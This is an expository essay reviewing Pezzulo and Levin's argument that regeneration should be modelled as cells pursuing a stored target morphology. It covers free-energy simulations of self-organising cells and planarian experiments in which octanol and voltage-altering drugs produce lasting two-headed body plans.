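# Pezzulo and Levin on top-down models in biology

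## The argument for explaining regeneration by goals

Regeneration is the regrowth of a lost or damaged body part. Humans and other mammals do little of it, but an adult salamander can replace a limb, a tail, an eye, a jaw, and parts of its heart and brain. When it loses a leg, cells at the stump multiply quickly and build the missing part, and growth stops once the leg is complete. Fields and Levin (2022) point out in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* that this happens wherever along the limb the cut falls, so the cells rebuild different amounts of leg but still end with the same leg. Biologists have identified many of the molecules that this regrowth requires. They know much less about how cells that each respond to their own surroundings build a limb of the right size and shape and then stop.

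In 2015 and 2016, the cognitive scientist Giovanni Pezzulo and the biologist Michael Levin proposed that biologists should model regeneration as the pursuit of a goal. They hypothesized that tissue stores some record of the anatomy it should have, and that cells act to reduce the difference between that record and the body's current state.

Three papers set out the argument. In April 2015, Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, published *Knowing one's place* with Levin, Biswa Sengupta and Pezzulo. It presents a mathematical model and a simulation in which eight identical cells sort themselves into a simple body with a head and a tail. Pezzulo and Levin (2015) gave the fullest statement of the argument later that year in *Re-Membering the Body*, a long perspective article in *Integrative Biology*. *Top-down models in biology* (2016), in the *Journal of the Royal Society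 Interface*, widened the comparison to physics and engineering. The Levin Lab's *Peer-Reviewed Papers* also includes joint work by the pair from 2018 and 2022, and Pezzulo and Levin (2026) argue that designers of machine intelligence should learn from how living things solved problems before nervous systems evolved.

### Target morphology, two kinds of model, and cell voltage

Pezzulo and Levin's central term is target morphology, which they define as the anatomical state that a body remodels towards and that, once reached, stops cells from multiplying and rearranging. This defines the target by the body's behaviour, so a salamander's leg would fit the definition even if nothing inside the salamander represented a leg. The claim that tissue stores its target therefore needs separate support. *On a Model of Pattern Regeneration Based on Cell Memory* (2015) comes closer to describing a mechanism.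 In its model, control cells retain the signals they received before the injury and compare them with the signals now arriving from the growing tissue. The target morphology is the shape at which the new signals match the old. The model relies on the conjecture that there is generally only one such shape, because otherwise the remembered signals would not determine which shape to build.

A bottom-up model derives the shape of a body from rules for molecules and cells, none of which describes the final shape. *Modeling Biology Spanning Different Scales* describes the general method, in which the modeller starts with individual elements and their interactions and studies the whole that results. New knowledge about one component can go straight into that part of the model, but the model needs a great deal of computing power and can grow too complicated to control. A top-down model explains or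 controls what cells do by reference to a large-scale state that the system works towards, such as a target morphology. The two approaches are compatible. For example, one can explain the temperature of a heated room by tracing the current through the thermostat's switch and the gas through the boiler, or by saying that the system holds the room at 20 degrees. Both explanations are true, but a person who wants a warmer room needs only the second.

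A stored target would need a physical medium, and Pezzulo and Levin's main candidate is electrical. Every cell has a membrane voltage, a difference in electrical potential between the two sides of its outer membrane. Protein pumps move ions (charged atoms) across the membrane, and protein pores called ion channels let them flow back. The voltage tends to be strongly negative in mature cells that have stopped dividing and closer to zero in embryonic, stem and tumour cells. Changes in voltage also affect what a cell does next by altering calcium and serotonin signalling, which in turn alters gene activity. Gap junctions, channels that let ions and small molecules pass between neighbouring cells, link these voltages across a tissue. Cells with open junctions between them settle at a common voltage, while closed junctions preserve boundaries between electrical regions. These electrical processes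 are slow compared with nerve impulses.

Channels open and close after the cell has made them, so two cells with exactly the same RNA and protein can have different voltages. A survey of gene activity would miss the difference, much as a list of the proteins in a brain would not reveal what its owner remembers. The comparison is fair, but whether a channel is open is itself a fact about a molecule, so the example shows a limit of gene and protein surveys rather than of molecular explanation.

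### The argument in five steps

This argument is reconstructed from the three papers, which do not set it out as a proof. It has five steps, some much more secure than others.

1. Bodies reach the same anatomy from different starting points. An early embryo cut in two can yield two complete animals, and a starving flatworm shrinks while keeping its proportions. A tail grafted to the flank of an amphibian slowly turns into a limb. Even the means can vary. Levin's *Darwin's agential materials* (2023) describes newts with extra copies of their whole genome, which have enormous cells. In an ordinary newt eight to ten cells cooperate to form a kidney tubule; in these animals a single cell wraps around itself and makes the same tube. This step is observation.

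2. Predicting shape from molecular rules is hard, and inverting the prediction is harder. Suppose a bottom-up model is a function F that takes a list p of molecular settings and returns a shape, M = F(p). Prediction means working out F(p) for a known p. The inverse problem is to find a p for which F(p) = M*, where M* is the shape a surgeon wants, such as a complete hand. There may be many such settings or none, and trial and error soon becomes hopeless: twenty genes, each of which an experimenter can turn up, turn down or leave alone, allow about 3.5 billion combinations. Friston and colleagues observe that detailed genetic data have not, in general, told researchers what large-scale shape will result or which components to adjust. That is an observation about present knowledge. The expectation that more molecular detail will not cure the difficulty is a forecast.

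3. Engineers and neuroscientists deal with complex systems through set points and error signals. A car's cruise control compares the actual speed with the chosen speed and uses the difference to adjust the engine. Neuroscientists explain an arm's reach towards food in similar terms. The success of these models in their own fields is a matter of record, and their extension to a growing limb is an analogy.

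4. Cells all over the body share much of the brain's signalling machinery. Ion channels, gap junctions and neurotransmitters operate in tissues that contain no nerve cells, and Pezzulo and Levin list many other molecules that take part both in memory and in the shaping of bodies. They add an evolutionary reason, which is that nerve cells arose by speeding up electrical processes that older cell types already used. The shared parts are an observation. The further idea that both systems run the same algorithms on those parts is a conjecture, and the paper presents it as one.

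5. Tissue may therefore store anatomical goals and pursue them. This is the conclusion, and it is a conjecture too.

The inference to a stored target is loose. A stored target would make a system converge on one outcome, but many systems converge without one. A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, though the bowl contains no record of where marbles should go. Shared components are even weaker evidence, since a doorbell and a computer both contain switches and copper wire. It would help to show that an experimenter can rewrite the target without changing the rest of the machinery. The argument therefore depends heavily on the flatworms and deer antlers in which a single intervention lastingly changes the shape that regrows.

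The argument has practical appeal because the cells could in effect solve the inverse problem themselves. If tissue holds its target in a form that people can read and write, a surgeon could change the target and leave the cells to work out the molecular steps. But the surgeon would first have to know which electrical pattern corresponds to which anatomy. Pezzulo and Levin call this mapping the bioelectric code, and they list cracking it among the tasks ahead. Until someone does, researchers must search for the voltage pattern that yields a hand instead of the genes that yield one. The new search may well be far easier, since a brief and very simple electrical stimulus can set off the regrowth of a tadpole's whole tail. That is a reason to try the approach, but it still assumes that tissue has such a code, and a top-down model of a tissue without one would give the surgeon no target to change.

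Some synthetic biologists have a similar complaint but conclude that understanding which components are sufficient requires building from the bottom up. *Engineering pattern formation and morphogenesis* (2020) makes this argument, observing that disabling a gene can show that a component is necessary, but never that the known components are enough. Someone who studied helicopters by breaking the engine, the transmission and the main rotor in turn might never suspect that the tail rotor mattered until they tried to build a helicopter. Friston and colleagues also regret that very few models show which dynamics are sufficient for a complex pattern to arise and then stop changing, but they propose a top-down principle as the remedy. Building from parts tests whether the list of parts is complete, whereas a top-down model, if it works, lets someone steer the system without a complete list.

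### The appeal to least action

*Top-down models in biology* aims to define top-down control in biology and to show where other sciences already explain things at higher levels of organisation. In the 2015 papers, top-down control means specifying an anatomical outcome and relying on the lower-level parts to adjust. The 2016 paper keeps the comparison with neuroscience and adds one with physics, where least-action principles are among the most successful laws.

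The principle of least action applies to whole paths. When a ball travels from one given point to another in a given time, the actual path, of all those it could take, makes a quantity called the action stationary. This means that a very small change to the path leaves the action unchanged to first order. The action is S = ∫ L dt, where L is the ball's kinetic energy minus its potential energy. Stated this way, the law seems to make the route depend on the destination, much as the growth of a limb is supposed to depend on a target morphology.

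The appearance does not survive a short calculation. Write x for the ball's position and v for its velocity, and shift the path slightly while keeping both ends fixed. The action stays unchanged for every such shift only if, at each instant,

d/dt (∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x.

With L = ½mv² − V(x), where m is the ball's mass and V its potential energy, this becomes m × acceleration = −dV/dx. That is Newton's second law, which involves only the force acting on the ball at its current position. The destination no longer appears in the equation, and a starting position and velocity are enough to compute the flight. The two formulations make the same predictions, and neither gives any reason to think the ball has a goal.

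The analogy with physics supports a modest claim, that a law about a whole process can be exact and useful even when a local law covers the same ground. It does not support the idea of a stored target, because a ball lacks the feature that makes the salamander puzzling. If the ball is knocked off course in mid-flight, it lands somewhere else, on a new path that obeys the principle just as well. Cruise control does correct for disturbances, so the argument has to rest on the analogy with control engineering, and the physics mainly makes it look more respectable. The electronics of a cruise control also obey local equations, yet its set point is real, so a local description of regeneration would not by itself refute a top-down one. The question is whether the tissue contains some part that does the job of the set point, so that changing that part changes the outcome.

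Minimum principles also risk circularity, a problem psychologists met when they used them to explain how people move. Engelbrecht's *Minimum Principles in Motor Control* reviews theories on which the body plans a movement so as to minimise some quantity. Several of them predict performance well, but the review also discusses this risk. With enough ingenuity, a theorist can find a quantity that almost any movement minimises. In regeneration, likewise, if the only evidence for a target morphology is the shape at which growth stopped, the target cannot explain why growth stopped there. Researchers would have to identify the target independently, preferably before the tissue has finished growing.

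### The limits the authors set

Words such as "memory" and "goal" can be misunderstood when applied to a stump of tissue. Pezzulo and Levin say that they posit "no conscious awareness", and they compare the processes they describe to the inherited instincts that guide insects' activities. They ascribe goals to the rearrangement of cells within one organism, not to evolution.

Pezzulo and Levin also accept molecular mechanisms. They write that electrical cues are "just one layer" of a system that also includes chemical gradients, gene networks and the material properties of tissue. According to *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, a 2016 review of work on flatworms, the building blocks of regeneration will probably include biochemical, electrical and physical forces, each with its own kind of model.

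All three papers describe the top-down approach as a complement to existing methods, and Pezzulo and Levin grant that for some systems bottom-up emergence is "a powerful framework". Even so, a common summary wrongly says that they want to replace molecular biology. Popular accounts encourage this misreading. *Biological holism*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, introduces Levin's work as a novel paradigm and places it in the tradition of complaints about reductionism. Pezzulo and Levin's own rhetoric contributes to it too. In the same article that grants the power of bottom-up emergence, they liken present-day bioengineering to behaviourism, the school of psychology that refused to speak of inner states, and recall that cognitive neuroscience supplanted it. Read without the rest of the article, that passage suggests they expect a similar replacement in biology.

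Supporters can also overstate what the papers achieved. In the project description *Novel Theory, Software, and Biological Strategies for Targeting Multiple Levels*, the Templeton World Charity Foundation credits Levin and Pezzulo with having "demonstrated" how cells encode and pursue large-scale outcomes. Pezzulo and Levin themselves called their model of this process "speculative" in 2015.

Pezzulo and Levin propose judging models by how well they help people change a body's anatomy in predictable ways. The best model by this test may be about genes, information or anything else, and it may be top-down, bottom-up or mixed. Levin later tried to make part of this comparison quantitative. In *Emergence of informative higher scales in biological systems* (2020), Hoel and Levin use information theory to determine the scale at which a model gives an experimenter the most information about what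 causes what. They find that a coarser model is sometimes more informative because it averages out noise.

The practical test is sensible for medicine, but it cannot settle every claim in the 2015 article. Pezzulo and Levin also maintain there that a stored anatomical goal would be "a true kind of memory", and that the likeness between brains and regenerating tissue is more than a metaphor. A top-down model could pass the test by giving surgeons excellent control over the regrowth of limbs, even if the tissue were more like the marble's bowl than like a brain.

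## Modelling growth as error correction

Pezzulo and Levin's simplest scheme for how tissue could use a stored target is the test-operate-test-exit loop from cognitive science. For example, a carpenter driving a nail checks whether its head is flush with the wood, strikes if it is not, and repeats until it is. In a regenerating limb, the test would compare the present anatomy with the target morphology, and each operation would be a round of cell division, movement or specialisation.

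Such a loop can cope with starting points that no fixed list of steps could cover. When experimenters rearranged tadpoles' faces so that the organs lay in the wrong places, the tadpoles still grew into frogs with normal faces. A fixed set of movements suited to a normal tadpole would have carried the organs to new wrong places. But the loop doesn't specify how tissue measures its anatomy or how it selects an operation that will help. Unlike the carpenter, who has only one thing to do, cells at a stump could do many things, most of which would make the limb worse.

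Control engineers handle that choice with internal models. A forward model takes the current state and a possible action and predicts what the system will sense next. An inverse model takes the current state and a desired state and returns an action that leads from one to the other. When someone reaches for a cup, an inverse model supplies the commands to the muscles, and a forward model predicts where the hand will be before the slower signals from the eye and arm arrive. Delays would matter in growth too. Tissue that kept dividing until it sensed a full-length limb would overshoot, because some divisions would still be under way.

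In the simulation by Friston and colleagues, cells have only a forward model of the signals they should sense once the body is complete, and they act to produce those signals. This avoids the need for an inverse model of a whole limb, which would require solving the same inverse problem that the surgeon cannot solve.

### Free energy

The mathematics starts from a generative model, which gives the probability of each combination of hidden state and sensed signal. For a cell, the hidden state might be its place in the body, which it cannot sense directly. Free energy is

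F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)].

Here s is the hidden state and o is the signals that the cell senses. The generative model gives p(o,s), the probability of that state and those signals occurring together. q(s) is the probability that the cell currently assigns to each state, ln is the natural logarithm, and E_q is an average over the states, weighted by q. q is only a set of numbers inside the simulated cell, though researchers in this field call it a "belief". In a real cell, the concentrations of signalling molecules might serve the same function.

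Since p(o,s) = p(s|o) × p(o), the same quantity splits in two:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s|o)] − ln p(o).

The first part measures how far the cell's belief is from the one Bayes' rule would give it. It is never negative, and is zero when the two agree. The second part, −ln p(o), is the surprise, which is large when the model gives the sensed signals a low probability. Free energy is therefore never less than surprise.

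Revising the belief reduces the first part but not the second, the surprise, because the signals stay the same. To lower the surprise, the cell has to act, by moving or releasing signals of its own, so that it senses something its model makes more probable. Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025), in *Five Fristonian Formulae*, present these two routes as the link between perception and action. In Pezzulo and Levin's example, a person who expects a cube but sees a sphere can either change their mind, treating the expectation as a hypothesis, or put a cube there, treating it as a goal.

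In an invented example, a cell's model predicts signals of (1, 0) in the head and (0, 1) in the tail. Both places are equally likely at the outset, and each signal carries normally distributed noise with a variance of 0.25. The cell senses (0.8, 0.3). The squared errors add up to 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13 for the head and 0.8² + 0.7² = 1.13 for the tail. The probability of sensing these signals in each place is proportional to exp(−error ÷ (2 × 0.25)), so the odds in favour of the head are exp(2 × (1.13 − 0.13)) = e², or about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.88. If the cell then moves to a spot where it senses exactly (1, 0), the error for the head falls to zero.

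| Stage of the illustration | Signals sensed | Probability of "head" | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revising its belief | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.50 | 1.71 |
| After revising it | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.88 | 1.28 |
| After moving | (1, 0) | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| After revising again | (1, 0) | 0.98 | 1.13 |

The result depends on how much weight the cell gives its signals. If the noise variance were 1 instead of 0.25, the same signals would raise the probability of "head" only to 0.62. Modellers call the inverse of the variance the precision.

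This cell becomes more like whichever end of the body it already resembles, so every cell in a tissue could become a head cell. For the cells to build a body, the signals each one expects must depend on where the others are.

### Eight cells with the same model

In Friston and colleagues' simulation, eight cells start at the same point on a flat surface, and their target is a shape with a head, body and tail. Every cell has the same generative model, which specifies the mixture of four chemical signals that a cell should release, and the mixture it should sense, at each of the eight places in that shape. The signals fade exponentially with distance. A fixed external gradient gives the cells another cue to their position, and their sensitivity to one another's signals increases steadily during the run.

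At each step a cell compares the signals it senses with those its model predicts, and updates the probability that it belongs in each place. It then moves along the local concentration gradients towards the signals it expects and adjusts its own output to suit its most probable places. This is difficult because the cells need each other's signals to find their places, and none of the eight starts in position. The expected concentrations are those that would arise if every place were filled. If two cells occupy the same place and leave another empty, the concentrations are wrong for their neighbours too, so the total free energy is lowest only when each cell has its own place.

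The run lasted 32 time steps, each representing several minutes. The cells scattered a little too fast, which briefly raised the free energy, and then moved towards their target positions. At about the eighth step they began to differentiate into the cell types of the head, body and tail, and free energy fell steeply. The resulting form was recognisable but imperfect, because Friston and colleagues stopped the run early to show the uncertainty that remained. Some cells had not settled between head and body types, or between body and tail, but none were split between head and tail. They report that a longer run resolved this uncertainty.

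To imitate regeneration, they ran the model for eight steps, cut the half-formed body in two and copied the cells in each half, keeping their positions and partial differentiation. Both halves lost a little of that differentiation and then rebuilt the whole form, although the head half took longer. Pezzulo and Levin later described this as "cutting a well-formed animal into two parts", which makes the simulation sound more like cutting an adult flatworm in two than it was.

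Disturbing the signals produced malformed bodies, even though the generative model stayed the same. Without the external gradient, the cells failed to spread out and remained uncertain of their places. Strengthening the vertical part of the gradient squashed the body vertically, and doubling the cells' sensitivity to their own internal signals stopped both migration and differentiation. Friston and colleagues also produced local faults. Reducing sensitivity to the signal that head cells release made the head small, and a similar change to another signal kept the body cells from differentiating.

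### A target written in advance

The simulation shows that cells can arrange themselves into a body and recover from a cut using only a shared description of the finished body and what they sense locally. It does not show that real tissue works this way. Friston and colleagues wrote the description into every cell by hand, so the appearance of a head and a tail is not evidence that real cells contain one. They also did not test whether a bottom-up model would do as well on the same task.

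Pezzulo and Levin consider the simulation top-down, even though it is built from local rules, because the free energy principle specifies a global quantity for the whole system to minimise while requiring only local exchanges between cells. The more important difference from a bottom-up model is that every cell in the simulation carries a description of the final shape. How the cells got that description still has to be explained.

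The model also leaves out much of what made the salamander puzzling. The simulated cells do not divide, and Friston and colleagues made the extra cells themselves after the cut, so the simulation cannot show how cells stop multiplying at the right time. The model also relies partly on an external gradient. They say that the scheme can run without it, but that the gradient makes the result more reliable with more than four cells and determines which way the body points. The model contains no membrane voltages or gap junctions and places the target in the genes, so it does not directly support the idea that tissue stores a target electrically.

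Friston and colleagues concede much of this. They call their generative model "fairly arbitrary" and say they chose four signals largely for aesthetic reasons, to suggest a parallel with the genetic code. The model also leaves out successive phases of development and any hierarchy of larger and smaller parts. They propose fitting such models to measurements of real tissue and comparing how well rival versions explain the data, as neuroscientists already do with recordings of brain activity. Pezzulo and Levin add that researchers still need tools for measuring the free energy of a living system.

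Both 2015 papers speculate that a body might learn part of its target as it grows. In Pezzulo and Levin's version, genes supply only rough preferences among states. Growth lowers free energy until the body reaches a stable form, which it records in electrochemical states as a new set of expectations. Later damage raises free energy, and the tissue returns to the recorded form. Friston and colleagues compare this to robots that learn a model of their own bodies and use it to recover from injury.

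Learning would explain how a target could change without a change in DNA, but it cannot explain every target. A salamander's tissue could have recorded a leg before the animal lost it. A tadpole with a scrambled face, however, has never had a frog's face, so if a target guides its repair, that target must come from somewhere other than the animal's own past. A body that recorded whatever it grew would preserve its birth defects as faithfully as its healthy parts, unless the inherited preferences were detailed enough to rule them out.

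### Two-headed forms and the steady-state objection

Kuchling, Friston and colleagues extended the model in *Morphogenesis as Bayesian inference* (2019; in print 2020). They simulated bodies with two heads or two tails, like those that experimenters had already produced in flatworms. They also simulated a single cell that signals and behaves abnormally, as a first step towards a model of cancer. Simple changes to inference could both cause a malformation and correct it, without any change to the generative model, which they suppose DNA specifies. They also find least-action principles hard to apply to open systems far from equilibrium, which is a further reason not to rely on the 2016 paper's analogy with physics.

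The model predicts that a change in signalling alone should deform a regenerating body, and that a second change in signalling should restore it, with no difference in DNA sequence. Simulating two-headed worms that have already been observed is a weak test, since a modeller can adjust the simulation until they appear. It would be more revealing to measure how long the change in the body lasts. If a treatment disturbs only the cells' inference, they should tend to return to the old target once their signalling recovers. A new body plan that persists through later amputations would suggest that the treatment had changed the target or had left the tissue stuck in another stable state.

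The physicist Arto Annila (2019), in *The art of abstraction*, objected that the mathematics requires a stationary system, while a developing body keeps changing. The derivation assumes that a system will settle into a long-run pattern in which it visits each of its possible states with a constant frequency. If such a system has a boundary between inside and outside, like a cell's surface, its internal states behave as if they were lowering free energy. But an embryo passes through each stage once and gains cells as it develops. Annila adds that "a morphing system does not know where it is on its way". On this view, a cell that follows a chemical gradient stops when the gradient has gone, and it is the modeller who steers the simulation towards a chosen end.

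Kuchling and colleagues answered their commentators in *Integrating variational approaches to pattern formation into a deeper physics* (2020). The 2015 derivation also provides a partial answer, because its equations describe both the settled pattern and the route towards it, so development can count as the approach to a steady state. Annila also grants that the model allows for how each cell's actions alter the conditions that other cells face. This defence is reasonable for a simulation with eight permanent cells but weaker for an embryo, where every division adds new variables.

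The simulation does not need the general theorem that every living system must lower its free energy, because a programmer can make simulated cells do so and watch what they build. But without the theorem, the mathematics gives no reason to expect real cells to do the same. Even if the theorem holds, it would cover so many systems that the fact that a particular tissue fits the description could not show that it stores a target.

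### Predictions about embryos and channels

The title of Pezzulo's commentary on the 2019 paper, *Disorders of morphogenesis as disorders of inference* (2020), became the theme of a later study that included a laboratory test. That study, *Active inference, morphogenesis, and computational psychiatry* (Pio-Lopez, Kuchling and colleagues, 2022), concentrated on precision, the weight that a system gives to its signals. Precision matters because the two ways of lowering free energy compete. A cell that expects to be in the head but senses that it is elsewhere can either move or abandon the expectation. To move, it has to temporarily discount the evidence that it has not yet arrived. Some neuroscientists explain symptoms of schizophrenia and autism by faults in this weighting, and Pio-Lopez and colleagues asked whether similar faults would deform a body.

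In three of their four simulations, abnormal precision or a failure to discount sensory input produced developmental defects. In the fourth, two cells had excessively high precision, and reducing both their signalling and their sensitivity to other cells' signals repaired the defect. The paper does not claim that particular psychiatric conditions match particular malformations.

For the laboratory test, they gave frog embryos thioridazine, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors and that, they suggest, may reduce sensory precision. The tadpoles developed anatomical defects, as the model predicted. This is a real prediction but not a demanding one, because many drugs deform embryos and a biologist with no interest in inference might have expected the same result. The link between the drug and precision is also an assumption. A harder test would be to measure how reliably treated cells respond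 to repeated doses of the same signal, then use that measurement to predict which organs will develop abnormally and how.

Other models represent the proposed electrical medium more directly. In *Multicellular adaptation to electrophysiological perturbations analyzed by deterministic and stochastic bioelectrical models* (2024), Cervera, Levin and Mafe model the effects of blocking a cell's potassium channels with barium ions. Less potassium leaves the cell, so its membrane voltage moves towards zero, and calcium may then enter through voltage-sensitive channels and shift the voltage further. They assume that this shift increases the transcription (copying into RNA) of a gene for another channel that helps restore the voltage. The Levin Lab also lists a 2026 paper by the same three researchers, *Top-down perspectives on cell membrane potential and protein transcription*.

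Researchers can measure both the voltage and the RNA for the second channel in the 2024 model. After the barium treatment, the voltage should shift first and the RNA should rise afterwards. If voltage is the trigger, holding it steady while the barium blocks the channels should prevent the rise. A molecular biologist could accept this as error correction without any talk of inference. However, the loop restores a cell's voltage, so a positive result would leave open whether tissue corrects its anatomy in the same way.

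## The experiments on stored body plans and their molecular explanations

Planarians are freshwater flatworms, a centimetre or two long, with a brain, two eyes and a branched gut. Lobo, Beane and Levin (2012) report in *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* that a piece as small as 1/279 of a worm can regrow the whole animal, and that a fragment cut from the middle always grows its new head and tail at the correct ends. Levin's laboratory has also produced planarians that keep regrowing the wrong body. These worms are the main evidence that an experimenter can alter a target morphology without changing the DNA.

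The experiments bear on three claims, which are that tissue holds a lasting state that affects what it regrows, that this state is electrical, and that it represents a goal. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the others, because a lasting state could be chemical, and a lasting voltage might not represent any anatomy.

### Two heads, cut after cut

Octanol is an alcohol that blocks gap junctions, the channels between neighbouring cells. Nogi and Levin (2005) reported two-headed worms after blocking these channels, and in 2010 Levin's laboratory showed that the change lasts. They cut off worms' heads and tails and soaked the trunks in octanol, and some trunks grew a head at each end. When they later removed both heads in plain water, these trunks grew two heads again, and continued to do so for months, until the worms were too small to cut. Two-headed worms also keep their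 body plan when they reproduce by splitting in two.

Leftover octanol cannot explain this, because the drug leaves the worm's tissues within a day. An unrelated side effect of octanol is also unlikely, because silencing the genes for three innexins, the proteins that form planarian gap junctions, produces two-headed worms too.

Pezzulo and Levin argue that chemical marks on the worm's chromosomes cannot be a sufficient explanation, since one would expect to find the marks in the extra head, which each cut removes. The remaining piece of trunk still regrows two heads, so the altered state must extend beyond the heads. But cells throughout the trunk could carry chemical marks as well as voltages.

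### Worms that only look normal

Most fragments treated with octanol grow a single head. For over a decade Levin's laboratory called these worms "escapees" and assumed that the drug had not affected them. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues tested that assumption by cutting the worms again.

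The researchers took trunk fragments from genetically identical *Dugesia japonica* worms and put them in 127 micromolar octanol within half an hour of cutting. They renewed the solution daily for three days, moved the fragments to spring water and counted heads on day 21. A quarter had two heads and 72% looked normal. They then cut the normal-looking worms again in plain water, in some cases eight weeks after the original treatment, and 23% of the fragments grew two heads, which untreated fragments of that size never do.

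| Worms cut | Treatment after the cut | Fragments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Octanol | 593 | 25% two heads, 72% normal-looking |
| Two-headed | Water | 100 | 100% two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Water | 155 | 23% two heads, 77% normal-looking |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% two heads, 75% normal-looking |
| Two-headed | SCH-28080, which makes membrane voltage more negative | 102 | 34% one head |
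| Normal-looking after octanol | SCH-28080 | 100 | 1% two heads |

Durant and colleagues call the altered but normal-looking worms "cryptic". The proportions stay about the same in later rounds of cutting, and a second dose of octanol does not change them. Two adjacent pieces of one worm can turn out differently, so the outcome does not seem to be fixed in advance for the whole animal.

The proportions also imply that either the front wound almost always forms a head or the two ends of a fragment influence each other. If each end independently had an even chance of growing a head, a quarter of the fragments would have two heads, as observed, but another quarter would have none. Only about 3% came out eyeless after the first treatment.

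### The evidence that the state is electrical

Durant and colleagues looked for signs of a hidden second head in cryptic worms and found none in the tissues, the distribution of dividing stem cells or the activity of several genes typical of heads and tails. The groups were small, with five to thirteen worms in most of the gene tests, and the researchers acknowledge that head genes not yet discovered might differ.

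Untreated worms have a region at the head end where the cells' membrane voltage is closer to zero than at the tail. A voltage-sensitive dye showed that cryptic worms had a similar region at the tail too. The dye revealed only the outermost cell layers, to a depth of about 50 micrometres, and the researchers concentrated on the cryptic worms that later grew two heads. If cryptic worms that later grew one head had the same voltage pattern, the pattern marks a worm as unstable but doesn't determine its next form. If they lacked it, the outcome was less random than it looked.

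The stronger evidence comes from changing the voltage. SCH-28080 makes planarian cells more negative inside by blocking a pump that exchanges hydrogen ions for potassium ions. When Durant and colleagues cut two-headed worms and treated them with the drug, about a third regrew as normal worms. These worms kept growing one head through at least four further rounds of cutting, while all 102 worms treated only with the drug's solvent stayed two-headed. The further rounds matter because the drug itself suppresses head formation and can produce headless worms from ordinary fragments, so a single round would prove little.

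Experiments that change the voltage in other ways support the same conclusion. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes how ivermectin, which opens chloride channels, produces two-headed worms when the surrounding solution makes the cells less negative. *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism* recounts older work from outside Levin's laboratory, in which Marsh and Beams used electrical signals to set the head-to-tail axis of regenerating planarians in the 1940s and 1950s. Lobo and colleagues add that weak currents produced two-headed worms and strong ones reversed the axis.

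Voltage can change which body a planarian grows, but it is less clear whether voltage also stores that change between cuts. Gap junctions carry small molecules as well as ions, so octanol interrupts chemical signals too. The nerve cords may also carry information about head and tail, since cutting them partway in a fragment treated with octanol can result in four heads. *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* (2019), another study from Levin's laboratory, tests the idea that transport along the nerves guides regeneration.

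An electrical store is at least physically plausible. *Bioelectric memory* (2015) models frog egg cells and mammalian cells and finds that a single cell with the right mixture of ion channels can hold either of two stable voltages. To look for such a store in a planarian, researchers could cancel the abnormal voltage in an uncut cryptic worm for a few hours. If the abnormal voltage returned when the treatment ended, something other than the voltage itself would be maintaining it.

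### The comparison with ambiguous pictures

In *Bistability of Somatic Pattern Memories* (2019; in print 2021), Pezzulo, LaPalme and colleagues propose that a cryptic worm holds two latent pattern memories, one for each body plan, and that an injury brings out one of them at random. They compare this to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit but never as a blend of the two. Likewise, a fragment grows either one head or two, rather than a patchwork of cells following different plans.

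Pezzulo and Levin draw a closer parallel with the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. When experimenters suddenly changed the cues around a rat, as if they had teleported it, activity in its hippocampus switched rapidly between the patterns for the old and new surroundings, then settled on the new pattern after a few cycles. Pezzulo and colleagues interpret this as a competition between two predictive models, which ends when one of them accounts for the incoming signals with less error.

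The comparison fits the all-or-nothing outcome, but it fits less well with how that outcome is reached. The rat's senses supply evidence about where it is, but a cut trunk has no obvious evidence that it should have two heads, so chance may decide the result without any comparison of predictions. A viewer of the duck-rabbit can also switch back, whereas a two-headed worm never does so without further treatment. If the hippocampal parallel is right, the voltage at a fresh wound might alternate between the one-headed and two-headed patterns before settling, and researchers could use the dye to look for this.

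Durant and colleagues offer a simpler account, in which a signal passing from the front of the worm to the back maintains the normal body plan. Octanol interrupts this signal, so head and tail pathways compete at the rear wound, with a random outcome. If a tail forms, it still has an abnormal voltage, which blocks the signal and leaves the next regeneration to chance as well. The model reproduces the observed proportions without a stored representation of either body plan.

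### Wnt, notum and later cuts

Molecular biologists have a well-supported explanation of what determines whether a wound forms a head or a tail. Cells towards the rear of a planarian release signalling proteins called Wnts, which raise the level of a protein called β-catenin in the cells that receive them. A high level leads to a tail and a low level to a head. The gene *notum* encodes Notum, an enzyme that disables Wnt proteins. *A functional genomics screen in planarians reveals regulators of whole-brain regeneration* includes Notum among the signals that inhibit Wnt at the front so that a head and brain can form.

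Silencing these genes has the expected effects. *The Role of Early Bioelectric Signals in the Regeneration of Planarian Anterior/Posterior Polarity* (2019) reports that worms regenerating without β-catenin or the gene wnt1 grow extra heads, while those without axin or APC, which help to break down β-catenin, grow two tails. The explanation is bottom-up because it needs only local chemical levels.

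Voltage and Wnt probably act in the same causal chain. Durant and colleagues think the voltage change very likely acts upstream of the genes that build a head. In one experiment, they waited two days, by which time all ten fragments they examined had switched on a tail gene at the rear wound, and then applied octanol for three days. The gene's activity disappeared in three of ten treated fragments and weakened in three more. In an earlier experiment, however, SCH-28080 suppressed extra heads even in worms with silenced β-catenin, so voltage may also affect later steps in building a head.

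Durant and colleagues argue that existing Wnt models do not explain why the two-headed form persists through repeated cuts. A fair comparison would require silencing β-catenin, waiting for its level to recover and then cutting the worm in plain water. If two heads grew again, disturbing Wnt would also have rewritten the body plan, but if only one grew, the change would have lasted only as long as the disturbance. Timing the cut is difficult because experimenters cannot switch off gene silencing on demand, and a worm that still lacked β-catenin would grow two heads whether or not it had stored a new body plan.

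This affects Pezzulo and Levin's 2015 claim that no other method had permanently reprogrammed the planarian body plan. If the claim is about blocking gap junctions, it is out of date, because Levin's own laboratory produced a lasting change in the opposite direction with SCH-28080 two years later. If it means that only electrical interventions can have this effect, it needs evidence from worms that are cut again after Wnt is disturbed, which the experiments on a single round of regrowth do not provide.

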